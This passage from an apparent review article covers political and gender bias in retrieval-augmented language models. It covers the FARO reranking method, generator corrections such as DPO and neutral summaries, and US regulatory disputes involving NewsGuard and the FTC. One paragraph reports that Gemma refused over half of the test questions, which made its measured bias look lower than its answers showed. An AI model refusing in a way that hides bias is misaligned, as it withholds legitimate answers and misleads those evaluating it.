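$$R_b=\sum_{p=1}^{5}w_pE_b^{\,p}+L_b+\epsilon$$

Here $E_b^{\,p}$ is the bias of the documents in place $p$, and $w_p$ is how strongly that place affects the answers. To find the weights, the researchers varied the mixture of liberal and conservative passages in each place, recorded the answers, and fitted the formula to them. On political questions, the first passages had the most influence on Llama and Gemma, while the influence on Qwen was spread more evenly across places.

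Their program, FARO, then reranks the passages without retraining anything. It gives each candidate passage an adjusted score for each place:

$$\text{relevance}-\frac{\mu}{N}\,w_p\,a$$

$N$ is the number of questions, and $a$ is −1 for a liberal passage and +1 for a conservative one. The strength of the correction, $\mu$, is negative when the answers lean left. Suppose a tenants' page about rent control has a relevance of 0.86 and a landlords' page 0.80. With 200 questions, a weight of 0.4 and $\mu=-20$, the correction is 0.04. The tenants' page drops to 0.82 and the landlords' page rises to 0.84, so the landlords' page is chosen instead.

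FARO tries 81 values of $\mu$. Of the rankings predicted to keep the bias between −0.1 and 0.1, it picks the most relevant. With five passages, the actual results were:

| Model | Political bias, before → after | Relevance kept | Gender bias, before → after | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.25 → 0.04 | 0.999 | −0.66 → −0.13 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 → −0.13 | 1.000 | −0.42 → −0.25 | 0.972 |
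| Mistral 7B | −0.37 → 0.08 | 0.893 | −0.50 → −0.15 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.42 → −0.04 | 0.877 | −0.48 → −0.09 | 0.953 |

Relevance is 1 if the system keeps the five most relevant of 20 candidates and 0 if it keeps the five least relevant. Across all the tests, which used two, three or five passages, the actual bias stayed within the limit in 17 of 24 cases. Gemma barely changed on politics, where FARO left its most relevant passages in place, presumably because the formula wrongly predicted that the answers would already be balanced enough.

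Reranking seems to reduce relevance only slightly, but the experiment can't show whether the reranked passages would produce more factual errors, because neither answer to the test questions is correct. A medical or legal system would need a separate test of accuracy.

FARO also requires a label showing which side each passage is on. The researchers' statements came with labels, but on the open web a person or another language model would have to label every page. The method allows for only two groups, and many pages about rent control argue for neither side or for several.

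It does improve on giving landlords and tenants two of the four places each, because it accounts for the model's own slant and for how closely the model follows the source in each place.

### Correcting the generator

Developers can leave the documents alone and change how the language model uses them. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in their experiment with stereotyped documents about gender:

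- They showed the model four worked examples of unbiased answers.
- They replaced words for men and women with placeholders, had the model answer that version, and used the result to guide a second answer, with an instruction to ignore stereotypes.
- They had GPT-3.5 write a short neutral summary of the documents, which the model received instead of the originals.
- They retrained the model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to give the better one. They used 8,000 dialogues, each with a less biased and a more biased reply.

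These are the bias scores on ambiguous questions, where 0 is best:

| Model | No correction | Worked examples | Placeholders | Neutral summary | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.5 | 25.2 | 0.0 | 6.4 | not tested |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 24.0 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 14.0 | 13.6 | 20.4 | 9.5 | not tested |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 4.6 | 2.4 | 16.8 | −3.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 14.7 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 10.1 |

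When the prompt included retrieved documents, placeholders worked perfectly for GPT-3.5 but made two of the Qwen models worse. Without documents, the same method had reduced Qwen-7B-Instruct's score from 10.0 to 0.7, so a correction that works on a model alone may fail once retrieval adds many stereotypes to the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO is effective, but its gains were modest. Of the two models that had both treatments, the neutral summary did better than DPO on one and about equally well on the other. Among the methods that didn't retrain the model, only the summary brought every model closer to zero. That makes sense, since it removes the prejudiced wording before the generator receives it. The summary is also generated text, so it could drop a qualification or introduce a mistake, but on this test it didn't reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it.

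Systems that check their own documents were not consistently safer. Corrective RAG discards passages that it judges irrelevant to the question and searches again, but a relevance check won't remove a prejudiced sentence that is on topic. With the stereotyped corpus, this method raised Qwen-7B-Instruct's score from 24.0 to 30.0. Self-RAG, which trains the model to decide when to retrieve and to evaluate what it finds, lowered the score to 17.6. But with documents that reversed the stereotypes, Self-RAG's score was 16.5, compared with 10.2 for the ordinary system.

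Another remedy is for the model to abstain or report that its sources disagree. Huq and colleagues found that simply asking models to do this worked poorly with most of them. Joren and colleagues had more success with a separate rule for when to decline than with training.

Refusing to answer can also make a biased system look fair. In Zhao and colleagues' gender test, Gemma refused 53.6% of the questions when given five passages, and each refusal counted as zero. Its overall score was −0.42, but its score on the 46.4% it answered was −0.42/0.464, or about −0.90, which means it named a man in about 95% of those answers. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system that refuses every question would have no measured bias.

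### Who decides what is balanced or reliable

Somebody chose the target for each of these corrections. In the gender tests, equal numbers of men and women count as fair. To make that reasonable, Zhao and colleagues avoided occupations in which real numbers would favor one answer. They also used fixed choices instead of an AI judge, which might be biased. They don't claim that equal numbers are right for every question. For example, giving both sides equal space would mislead readers about vaccine safety.

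Reliability ratings raise the same problem. In a filing with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), NewsGuard (2026) says that both the conservative channel Newsmax and the left-wing site Consortium News have accused it of bias, and calls the accusations baseless. A court dismissed Consortium News's defamation suit. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence of neutrality, since a rater can treat one side worse and still draw complaints from the other.

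NewsGuard is suing the FTC, which enforces US competition and consumer protection law. When the advertising groups Omnicom and IPG merged in 2025, the FTC attached conditions that NewsGuard calls a blacklist, because they discourage advertising agencies from buying its ratings. The FTC also demanded documents from the company. In its February 2026 complaint (NewsGuard, 2026), the company quotes a Supreme Court opinion that the government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". It also accuses the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, of threatening to use the agency's powers to make online publishers obey.

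The FTC replied that it was investigating collusion in digital advertising, that NewsGuard couldn't show retaliation, and that the company had misrepresented Ferguson's remarks (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*). The competition argument is serious. One advertiser that avoids a website is making its own choice, but if the largest agencies all follow the same list, a low score can cut off much of the site's income.

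The FTC later withdrew its demand for documents after reaching settlements with terms it called "materially identical" to the Omnicom conditions. NewsGuard said this made the harm worse. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, a NewsGuard attorney said the judge refused a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown irreparable harm.

NewsGuard appealed to the D.C. Circuit. On 6 October 2026, its attorney told the judges, "In our system, the First Amendment restrains governmental actors and protects private ones," according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked the attorney what harm the FTC had caused. At an early stage of a similar case, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the same court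 had refused to suspend an order that blocked the FTC's demand for documents from a liberal media watchdog. Neither ruling decided whether anyone's ratings or criticism were fair.

The US government has also set standards for AI answers themselves. A July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A policy statement on "AI accuracy", which the FTC put out for public comment until 31 July 2026, could apply to chatbots that the general public uses.

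Supporters of such rules can argue that a company deceives its customers if it advertises an objective assistant but secretly tilts its answers in any direction. Masnick (2026), in *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke*, calls the FTC's plan unconstitutional and expects the agency to use it against answers that conflict with the president's politics. The article mentions a former FTC lawyer who sarcastically asked for a quarterly "schedule of values" so companies would know which views to support.

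Private curation can also do harm. If every large chatbot ranked its sources by one company's scores, that company's mistakes would affect readers who had never heard of it. But a chatbot's maker can drop a private rater or offer readers a choice of several, while a federal standard applies to all the companies it covers.

A neutrality rule would also have to specify whether the retriever's ranking or the model's answers must be neutral. Kim and colleagues got politically balanced answers from Mistral only with a retriever that strongly favored conservative documents. An inspector would find a deliberate political tilt in that system's ranking but none in its answers.
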